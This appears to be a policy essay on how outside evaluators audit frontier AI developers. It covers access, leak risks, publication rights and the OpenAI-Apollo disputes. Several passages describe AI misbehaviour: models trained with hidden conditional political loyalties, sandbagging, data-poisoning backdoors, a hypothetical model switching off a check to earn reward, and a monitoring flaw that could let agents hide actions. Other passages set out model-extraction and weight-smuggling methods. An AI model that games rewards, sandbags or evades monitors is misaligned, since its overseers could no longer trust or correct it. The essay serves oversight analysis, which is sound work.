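Prompting fails badly when a behaviour depends on a condition that the evaluator doesn't know. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage violence that would benefit one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. In suitable conversations, the models did this about 70% of the time. Five prompting techniques never exposed the behaviour unless the auditor knew the politician's name, even when the auditor knew what kind of user would trigger it. With the name, the best success rate was 17%.

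There are too many combinations of politician and condition for an auditor to test them all. With 1,000 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, she would need a million conversations to check for this one kind of loyalty.

Reading the training data worked better. An AI model rated how worrying 100 randomly chosen training conversations were. When one in eight conversations was harmful, five of the seven with the top rating were harmful. When one in 32 was harmful, one of the three with the top rating was. These counts are tiny, but a single harmful example is enough to start an investigation.

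Real cases could be much harder. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If those documents were hidden among ten million others, a random sample of 100 would include one only about 0.25% of the time. An attacker might also write examples that look harmless. Lamerton and Roger didn't try any white-box tools, but they suggest that probes might succeed where their prompts failed.

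### A conclusion the evidence didn't support

Games can't show what evaluators gain from confidential material at a real company. In May 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material.

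METR decided that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, and METR objected to its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

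It accepted the conclusion anyway because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do such work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

Confidential access therefore helped METR judge Anthropic's reasoning more than it helped METR judge the risk. An outsider could have criticised the logic of a published argument, but would have struggled to find the miscounted answer from a summary of the results. METR's criticism also seems to have improved the report, since METR published a second review to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make. This is a single case, and the error was small.

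### Matching the access to the claim

Some claims can be checked without confidential access. A single transcript can prove that a model will give dangerous instructions. Ordinary queries are also enough to compare how products from several companies treat the same users, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that such tests work regardless of how each model is built. Evaluators still need to send enough queries, and Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits on public products can prevent statistically meaningful results.

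The British game is good evidence that evaluators should be able to fine-tune a model before they accept a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability, since training on one example revealed an ability that prompts had failed to bring out. A controlled interface would be enough for this fine-tuning.

The evidence that reading activations helps evaluators is weaker. They have the best reason to ask for this access when they suspect that a model's account of itself is false, but even then current tools add little and sometimes mislead. If a developer refused it today, evaluators would probably lose less than if it refused fine-tuning or control over the prompt. That could change quickly if the tools improve.

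Verifiers need records, and often staff who can explain them, to check claims about how a developer trained, monitored or used a model. These records include training data, which helped auditors in both auditing games where they could read it. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for conclusions about a whole company that rest on tests of one part of it.

The British blue team spent 240 person-hours, equivalent to two working weeks for three people, and still did not run the test that would probably have caught Oak. With more time, evaluators can also repeat a test that gave a suspicious result before they accuse a developer.

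Claims that depend on the developer's honesty remain the hardest to check. The British red team behaved as a dishonest developer might, and a blue team misjudged three of five models even with the weights and permission to fine-tune. Brundage and colleagues reserve their highest level of assurance for audits that could rule out serious deception by the company, but don't consider such audits feasible yet.

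## What could leak, and which arrangement stops it?

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the danger of leaks when they limit what evaluators may see. The danger depends on the secret. Stealing a model's weights requires transferring a very large file, but an evaluator could simply remember a training method.

### Seven risks and eight kinds of access

The RUSI taskforce (Hurel and colleagues) consulted 39 experts, some of them from AI developers, and described seven security risks. It treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

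Their matrix rates how much each kind of access adds to each risk. A "high" rating means the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be significantly harder without it. The summary refers to six kinds of access, but the matrix has eight rows: prompts and replies, reading a model's internals, changing them, configuration, training data, evaluation results, connected tools, and the computers that run the model. Of the 64 combinations of access and risk, 13 have a high rating.

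| Risk | What happens | Access with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training another model on the replies | Reading internals |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Training data |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | Changing internals |
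| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | Prompts and replies; changing internals |
| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals something secret | Reading internals; training data; evaluation results |
| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's login | Computers that run the model |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's access still works after it should have ended | Changing internals; connected tools; computers that run the model |
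| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to cause harm | Changing internals |

Changing a model's internals, including by fine-tuning, has four high risk ratings, more than any other kind of access. Yet fine-tuning exposed the sandbagging model Cedar in the British auditing game. Much of the danger comes from an intruder altering a model that other people use. An evaluator can instead fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's machines, and the developer can delete it afterward. The copy could still be dangerous while it exists, so the developer would have to log what the evaluator asks it.

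In the matrix, reading internals is the only type of access rated high for model theft. That row covers both activations and weights, and the reason given for the rating is that weights and architecture can be copied directly. An evaluator who sends a probe to the developer's machines and gets back an error rate never holds any weights, so the rating is a good reason to refuse her a copy of the model but not to refuse the probe.

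Accidental exposure and access persistence account for six of the 13 high ratings. Both have fairly simple remedies, such as logins that expire automatically and a checklist for the end of each evaluation. Evaluation results need particular care because they can describe flaws that the developer hasn't yet repaired. After testing OpenAI's monitoring system, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report. Reuters reported that one flaw could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Until OpenAI patched that flaw, a leaked copy of the report could have helped an attacker evade the system.

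Hurel and colleagues also divide up the work of preventing leaks. They assign every technical control, including enclaves, restricted interfaces and expiring logins, to developers. Developers and evaluators share the contractual controls and almost all the procedural ones, such as staff training, secure storage of transcripts and prompt reports of a breach. No control falls to evaluators alone. The table of controls has no row for model manipulation, although the "sandboxed fine-tuning" listed under jailbreaks would help prevent it.

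Developers would have to build most of the missing technical safeguards themselves, which weakens their case for refusing access on security grounds. Evaluators still have to secure their own systems, as the theft of METR's key showed.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix shows where attacks could happen, but not how often they occur.

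### A terabyte at 100 megabytes a day

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and the developer stores each in one byte. The weights then take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. If the developer lets 100 megabytes of reviewed output leave the protected environment each day, a thief who used the whole allowance to smuggle out weights would need

1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB a day = 10,000 days

or about 27 years. The model would be obsolete long before then. Storing each parameter in half a byte, at some cost in quality, would still leave almost 14 years. But if the developer gave 100 evaluators separate allowances of 100 megabytes and they worked together, they could finish in 100 days. The limit therefore has to cover everything that leaves the environment, including output that goes to the developer's own staff. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict the flow of data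 out of the systems that hold its weights.

People could not review that much output themselves. A hundred megabytes is about 17 million words of English, and someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so the developer would need about 140 readers or, more realistically, software. A thief could also disguise weights as ordinary text that a reader would approve. Unlike inspection, the output limit works even if every reviewer is fooled.

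The daily allowance also restricts honest evaluators. If a model works internally with lists of 10,000 numbers, stored in two bytes each, the activations at one layer take up 20 kilobytes per token. The allowance would then cover 5,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, which is another reason to analyse activations on the developer's machines. Replies take up much less space. An evaluation with 100,000 replies of 5,000 tokens each produces about two gigabytes of text, which could be exported in 20 days.

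Those two gigabytes could also help a rival train a model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues count this as model theft and note that in 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models. A developer cannot tell a distiller from an evaluator by volume alone, but might be able to from their prompts. An evaluator testing for biological risk would ask mostly about biology, while someone collecting training material would ask about almost everything. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing patterns of queries as well as forbidding distillation by contract.

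Volume limits protect other secrets much less. A million lines of training code, at 40 characters a line, come to 40 megabytes and could leave in a day. An architectural idea fits in a sentence, and a 100-character sentence would use one millionth of the daily allowance.

Even a small output can reveal such a secret. An output with *N* possible values carries at most log₂(*N*) bits of information. The enclave test described earlier, with 400 questions about pathogens, releases one score between 0 and 400, which carries fewer than nine bits. A thief would need more than 900 billion such tests to extract a terabyte. But if the evaluator's program could read the model's activations, it could encode the model's width in the scores of two tests. To prevent this, the developer has to check what the program calculates as well as how much it returns.

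### Reading a design from the replies

Ordinary use of an interface can reveal part of a model's design. Hurel and colleagues cite 2024 research in which Nicholas Carlini and others extracted part of a commercial language model through queries.

The method exploits the model's last layer. Suppose a model works internally with lists of 4,000 numbers and chooses among 100,000 tokens. For each prompt, the last layer calculates all 100,000 logits from one list of 4,000 numbers. If someone collects the complete logits for many different prompts, then after about 4,000 prompts, each new set will be a weighted sum of earlier ones. The point at which this happens reveals the model's width. The logits also reveal the last layer's weights, apart from an unknown mathematical transformation. That layer has 400 million weights, or 0.04% of a trillion-parameter model. The earlier layers are much harder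 to recover because their effect on the output is not a simple weighted sum.

OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the extraction harder. An interface can return probabilities for only a few tokens, round the probabilities, or add random noise to them.

Rounding the probabilities would be a bad choice for evaluators, who need to estimate the risk of rare replies. A reply that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has a probability of 0.0001, which becomes zero when rounded to two decimal places. Evaluators need only the probabilities of the words in the text they are scoring, so a developer could instead give them exact probabilities for a limited number of tokens per prompt and watch for anyone assembling complete lists of probabilities.

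### What people carry in their heads

An output limit cannot stop an evaluator from remembering what she has read. Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies and evaluators were discussing two safeguards: having company employees observe embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

An observer can notice an evaluator opening files unrelated to her task, but cannot tell what she remembers. The observer may also learn how her tests work. Limiting each evaluator to one company at a time would do more to prevent her from mixing up what she learned at rival firms, but it would require more people. If METR wanted six evaluators at each of the four companies in its spring pilot, it would need 24 evaluators. It would also have to decide how the teams could compare findings without exchanging secrets.

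The field is small, so the same people are likely to work with several companies. Ryan Greenblatt had employee-level access at Anthropic by 2025, and METR hired him as a contractor the following year to help analyse OpenAI's logs. A rule against working with two companies at once would not cover someone who worked with them in successive years.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for auditors who join a developer. Their aim is to keep auditors independent, but a waiting period also protects secrets because technical knowledge loses value with time. A six-month wait might last until a forthcoming product is public, but it might end while a new training method is still valuable and unknown to competitors.

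Developers already use long waiting periods for their own staff. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind kept some senior researchers in Britain out of other jobs for a year on full pay. Contracts that stop people from joining a competitor are unenforceable in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A ban on an evaluator's next job would probably be unenforceable there too. A developer could more easily agree with METR on which staff METR assigns. For example, they could agree that nobody who has seen the developer's training records will work on a rival's evaluation for six months. METR would have to keep paying anyone affected and find them other work.

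A clean team limits the number of people who learn a secret. When competing companies plan a merger, they often let a small group examine both companies' prices and customer lists. The group passes on only its conclusions, and its members normally have no part in setting either company's prices. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, where part of the audit team would see certain information on site under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. They suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse information too sensitive even for that group.

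A clean team would be especially useful for architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR because it considers the risk of a leak high. Architecture can matter a great deal to safety. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had earlier warned colleagues that new designs could make models harder to understand or control, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Two members of an evaluation team could examine a new design and tell the others only whether it would make the model write out less of its reasoning. The others would have to trust them, and those two would be hard to assign to another company for some time afterwards.

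### Leaks on record

The closest documented precedent for a leak through evaluators is Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023. Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of the language model's weights, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on human and technical errors and inadequate protection. The case is strong evidence against handing out weights, but much weaker evidence about access that leaves the weights on the developer's machines.

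Most of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues use to illustrate the risks involve customers, criminals or employees. In one, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the company's AI data centres. In another, an Anthropic contractor left a folder open to the public with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. None of their examples shows an outside safety evaluator passing a developer's methods to a rival.

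OpenAI dismissed the three researchers as a result of its investigation into a suspected leak of this kind. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. One of the dismissed researchers, Mikita Balesni, told The Wall Street Journal that investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source and asked to see the researchers' messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear.

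OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) includes no more specific account from OpenAI of what they did. All three deny sharing secrets, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak. The public evidence does not establish that any secret reached an outsider.

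Even if OpenAI's suspicion were right, the usual controls on evaluators, such as an escort or a laptop that stays in the building, would not have prevented the leak, because it allegedly went through employees' private phones. The investigation may also have done harm. Another of the three, Tomek Korbak, says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside evaluators.

The small number of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Embedded evaluation has existed for just a few months, companies have little reason to announce leaks, and an idea that someone remembers leaves no trace. But evaluators would add little to a risk that developers already accept. Thousands of employees know some of these companies' methods, and in California they can leave for a rival at any time. Evaluators are a much smaller group, though they may see several companies' secrets in a short time.

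### Protecting each secret

The danger of leaks is therefore a strong reason to keep weights on machines the developer controls and to limit what leaves those machines. The developer can do both without restricting the questions evaluators may ask. There is a better case for restricting questions about architecture and training methods, but even there a clean team could examine much of what the other evaluators may not see.

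Customer data are easier to keep out of most evaluations. NNSA and Anthropic used invented prompts instead, and when an evaluator needs to know about real conversations, a remote query can be limited to returning a count.

Evaluators' test questions need protection from the developer, but most arrangements don't provide it. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) gave the company the right to review safety researchers' prompts and the model's replies to enforce its rules. This is a sensible way to catch misuse, but researchers have to assume that OpenAI can read their tests.

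The ratings in the table assume that the developer and the evaluator use one arrangement without the others.

| Arrangement | Weights | Methods | Customer data | Evaluator's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance and guarded rooms | Strong, if nobody can carry out devices or connect to outside networks | Weak against memory; espionage law does not cover most company secrets | Strong, if staff see only what their task requires | Strong, if the evaluator's side controls the room |
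| Contract | Weak; damages cannot undo a theft | Weak; misuse of an idea is hard to prove | Moderate; a leak is easier to recognise | Moderate; depends on the developer keeping its promise |
| Embedding | Strong, if work stays on the developer's systems and output is limited | Weak without exclusions, clean teams or cooling-off periods | Strong, if the developer excludes the data | Weak; tests run on the developer's systems |
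| Interface | Strong, with a limit on total output | Moderate; replies can reveal some design details | Strong; most tests need none | Weak; the developer can read prompts and code |
| Enclave | Strong against software attacks, weaker against someone with access to the hardware | Moderate; someone must check what the program can reveal | Strong, if only totals leave | Strong, with the same weakness to physical attacks |
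| Proof | Strong, if the proof is zero-knowledge | Moderate; some systems reveal the architecture | Strong, if only the proven answer leaves | Weak; the developer must see the questions to run them |

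## Who decides what evaluators may see and publish?

A developer can use the same confidentiality clause to keep a training method from its rivals or a failed test from the public. Readers of the published report would struggle to tell which was withheld, because in both cases a passage is missing and the developer calls it confidential.

Some facts are both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Suppose an evaluator reads 2,000 attempts from a training run and finds 40 in which the model switched off a check and still earned a high reward. She concludes that the training gave the model a reason to subvert its developer. To persuade a sceptic, she would have to give the rate, show some transcripts and explain how the developer calculated the reward. But the transcripts show which tasks the developer trains on, and the reward formula would help a rival. If the developer removes the transcripts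 and the formula, the reader can't tell whether the model cheated deliberately or a faulty program scored a crash as a success. If it removes the rate too, the reader can't tell whether this happened in 40 attempts or 1,000.

An author can sometimes publish the evidence without disclosing the secret. For example, a technique allegedly makes OpenAI's Astra reveal less of its thinking. People who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour need to know that such a technique exists and how much it hides, but not how to reproduce it. This never protects the secret completely, though, because a rival that learns a technique works has a good reason to look for it.

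Developers also change their minds about what has to stay secret. After announcing its embedded pilots, OpenAI published figures over time for the perplexity, or prediction error, of its base models, which have had only the first, general stage of training. These figures help a competitor judge how far behind it is. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI suggested the measure as a way for outsiders to follow progress and help pace it.

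### What the companies asked for in October

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

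Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides get to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

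The people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous and may have wanted to strengthen the evaluators' hand. Still, the companies' replies don't rule out a good deal of control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic says it approves newcomers' reports because newcomers are still learning how its models operate. They could certainly misread its data, but a right to comment would be enough to catch such mistakes, and a right of approval also lets the company block a correct finding. OpenAI denies that it approves whole reports but doesn't say how much it may cut from them.

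How much a developer may cut from an evaluator's report depends on what the contract counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator cannot publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, where suppliers rarely need to tell the public anything. But almost everything an evaluator learns inside a developer's offices is non-public, so if the contract treats all non-public information as confidential, the developer can object to nearly all of the evidence.

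The terms for outside evaluators have improved. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that it included outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models and their tests. Unless a finding was also published elsewhere, it reached the public in OpenAI's words, if at all. OpenAI's outside evaluators now write their own reports.

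### What each evaluator may publish

| Evaluator | Who controls the report | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can disclose about omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tier at Anthropic (SecureBio) | Anthropic must approve publication | Anything | – |
| Middle and top tiers at Anthropic (METR is in the top tier) | The evaluator | Passages it redacts | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence; staff statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
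| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions; which access requests OpenAI declined |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, Hugging Face report | METR and Redwood | Non-public information | Whether anything else important to their conclusions was missing |

Apollo Research plans two reports from its pilot with OpenAI, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to terms quoted by thezvi. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers OpenAI's agreement to it an essential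 part of the pilot.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish a claim on an OpenAI employee's word alone. If an engineer says that the monitoring software missed a whole group of machines in March, for example, Apollo has to obtain a company attestation, in which OpenAI formally confirms the statement, or establish the fact some other way, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumour, and the engineer may well be mistaken about another team's work. But a request for attestation also alerts OpenAI to the remark and may reveal who made it, particularly since both sides must keep formal conversations on record.

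How much the public can learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses. Suppose that 20 of every 100 statements Apollo submits are true and damaging, and that OpenAI declines to confirm 80% of those but only 20% of the others, which may be wrong or reveal a harmless secret. It would decline 16 damaging statements and 16 others, so a reader who heard of a refusal could reasonably put the chance of a real problem at 50%. If OpenAI declined everything, that chance would stay at 20%, and the reader would learn nothing from a refusal.

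Transluce has editorial control of its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests caught 90% of deceptive behaviour in the released models and 30% in an internal one. The public report would include only the 90% figure. Everything in it could be true and still mislead readers about OpenAI's testing, just as Facebook's dataset misled academics because it was missing users. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding what its next product can do, but that interest weakens once the product is on sale. If the ban ended when a model was released, OpenAI could still protect its launch, and Transluce could publish the finding afterwards.

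Delaying publication can be justified when a report describes a flaw that the developer has not yet repaired, as METR and Redwood's report on OpenAI's monitoring did. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators include disclosure periods. A fixed limit matters because a developer that can extend the period indefinitely can block publication. The EU's Code of Practice normally allows a delay of at most 30 business days.

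Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare Transluce's terms with Apollo's or METR's and see what each had to give up. But a disclosure standard does not give evaluators access or let them publish more. Transluce can document the ban on publishing internal-only results and still be bound by it. A public letter from evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers including Geoffrey Hinton, also calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

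### Who picks the evaluators, and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the organisations that examine them. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticises this power and points out that OpenAI can offer each evaluator different terms. Some screening is unavoidable when evaluators will see unreleased models, but it would be easier to trust if OpenAI had to give a reason for each rejection and the evaluator could publish how many people OpenAI had rejected.

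Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the cost of computing. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which the Illinois audit law allows by letting developers hire and pay their own auditors. But a nonprofit that refuses the developer's money has to find donors to fund its staff's time on site, and those donors may have their own opinions about AI companies.

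Commercial ties can matter even when nobody pays for the evaluation. Anthropic named Faculty, which Accenture owns, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic have been business partners since December 2025, when they announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. The objection is that Accenture earns money by helping customers adopt Claude, so its business would suffer if Faculty reported that Claude is dangerous. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Keeping Faculty's evaluators apart from Accenture's sales staff would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because Accenture would still own Faculty.

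According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that rejected such an offer has shown some independence, but it also knows that the company whose models it is examining might make another.

Access can be worth more to an evaluator than a fee. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood acknowledged something similar after the Hugging Face investigation. They said that OpenAI had redacted non-public information and that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also said that they had worried about deterring developers from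 inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

METR and Redwood had no reason to invent that admission, so it is better evidence of pressure than a critic's suspicion, but it does not show that they softened a finding. During the same investigation, they told OpenAI that its data had gaps, and on their third visit they received a more complete set of transcripts. Evaluators who mainly wanted to please the company would probably not have mentioned the gaps.

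### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

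Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, according to his account in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He says that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

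OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke its rules on sensitive information. On 9 October, its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the company forgives good-faith mistakes, has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and generally keeps employment matters private. People familiar with the matter had earlier told The Wall Street Journal that the alleged offence was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

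Outsiders can't determine whether the three people OpenAI dismissed mishandled information, as the company says. OpenAI may have evidence that it would be wrong to publish, and the three have an interest in defending their own version. All three have discussed their dismissals in public, so privacy is now a weaker reason for OpenAI to stay silent, but a fuller account might disclose the information it says they mishandled. An independent person could read the evidence in confidence and say whether it supports OpenAI's conclusion without revealing it.

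Employees will draw conclusions anyway. If the rule that Korbak allegedly broke is unclear to someone whose job was to talk to METR, it will be even less clear to an engineer whom an evaluator stops in a corridor, and her safest course is to say nothing. Anthropic handles this better by letting staff talk freely to METR than OpenAI does with its list of authorised contacts, provided that Anthropic stands by its policy the first time an employee says something embarrassing.

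On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other oversight bodies, urging the company to keep working with outside researchers because they feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and it did not withdraw completely: in November it signed an agreement with METR. That agreement is still much narrower than METR's October proposals. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, which OpenAI cut down to one training run. It had also asked to investigate internal incidents, with Hugging Face as the example, but the November pilots include no such investigation.

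Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside evaluators bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer. thezvi observes that OpenAI's November announcement referred to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. That is a convenient standard for OpenAI, because the one-page accord does not describe how independent reviews should work.

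### One part of one model's training

In early December Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving its evaluators the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's scope as covering only the reinforcement learning part of one model's training. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports, citing TechCrunch, that outside experts thought this restriction would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend.

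Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI planned to give at the start. He was disappointed that Meinke was trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. He said that evaluators had access to the largest training run in the company's history, its transcripts, the monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. OpenAI did not specify what was inaccurate in Meinke's statement, and neither side publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused.

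The replies contradict each other less than their tone suggests, because one very large run can provide a great deal of material and still be only one part of one model's training. Whether that is enough depends on which of Apollo's four claims is being checked. With checkpoints and transcripts from a single run, Apollo could try to draw out subversion in tests and study whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable in that run. It could establish whether that run rewarded subversion, but not whether other runs did. It could say very little about whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, because that evidence is in the records of employees' everyday work with the models.

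The restriction may also make the four pilots less varied than they appeared. OpenAI had already assigned METR to its largest reinforcement learning run, apparently the same run. Two teams on one run could check each other's work, but problems in every other run would go unexamined.

OpenAI's best defence is that the pilot has two stages and that Chen was talking about initial access. According to UA.News, Apollo had also agreed to access limited to particular claims, models and periods, so it knew that OpenAI was not opening everything. However, in its November announcement, OpenAI promised selected models and checkpoints, in the plural, for the first stage. The agreement apparently left enough unsettled for both sides to sign it with different expectations. Because OpenAI controls the systems, it can act on its own reading while the argument continues.

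Researchers at Nightingale had warned in a memo that Apollo had too little access for what it had to check and would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That result would be honest but disappointing after four months' work by six people. The outcome now depends on the talks and on Apollo's final report, which has no public release date.

The complaint does show that Apollo's right to explain its limits has some practical effect, since Apollo criticised OpenAI in public while its access still depended on OpenAI's goodwill. But using that right annoyed Chen, and a smaller evaluator with less of a reputation might have kept quiet.

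### Who could settle the disagreements

Disclosing redactions is the easiest remedy, and the evaluators at OpenAI already have it in some form. A reader who sees that a passage is missing at least knows to be careful. But if every report contains redactions, readers learn little from knowing that OpenAI made some. It would help more if the evaluator marked where each cut was made, gave its category (a training method, say, or a customer's data) and stated whether the conclusion would stand without the removed material. In the example of the 40 attempts, a note that OpenAI had removed the rate would alarm a reader far more than a note that it had removed a reward formula. Disclosure still leaves the developer to decide what to redact, and no independent party checks whether it keeps a promise not to redact findings merely because they are unfavourable.

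Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The committee can read results on internal-only models without exposing them to rivals. It may also have more influence over a release than the public does. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little effect on real decisions. However, the foundation depends on the success of the company the committee oversees. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is independent only of OpenAI's managers, not of the company. If the committee did not act on a bad report, the public would have no way of knowing.

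Sending the full report to a government body as well would reduce that problem. A regulator could also choose the evaluators, which would answer the objections to Faculty and to OpenAI's approval of individual staff. The European Commission can already do this under the AI Act, and developers have no veto over its experts. But a regulator has its own duty of secrecy and sometimes its own reasons not to publish. The British government stopped publishing the Huawei oversight board's reports, and the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research. A regulator therefore improves the choice of evaluator and the depth of access more reliably than it improves what the public learns, unless the law also requires it to publish its conclusions.

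Courts are better at forcing companies to disclose documents, but they usually act after the harm is done. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal records. A company normally has to persuade a judge that secrecy is justified to keep a court filing sealed, whereas OpenAI can redact Apollo's report without outside approval.

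A contract between developer and evaluator could send disputes over access or redactions to a neutral arbitrator. The arbitrator, bound to secrecy, could read the disputed passage and weigh how much a rival would gain from it against how much readers would lose if it were withheld. At present Transluce takes such disputes to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives, and finally to the Safety and Security Committee, so everyone who hears the case belongs to OpenAI or its parent. Other fields already let someone other than the owner make these decisions. An American contracting officer can strike out an unjustified restriction on a contractor's software, and an EU regulator has 15 days to rule on a platform's objection to a researcher's request.

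Arbitration needs no new law, but it needs a developer willing to be overruled about its own secrets. It also needs arbitrators who understand model training and don't work for a competitor, and few people qualify. They would be most useful in disputes about scope, since they can't restore evidence that an evaluator never got to see. In Apollo's case, an arbitrator could have asked Meinke which request OpenAI had refused, asked Chen what Meinke had got wrong, and ruled while some of the four months remained.
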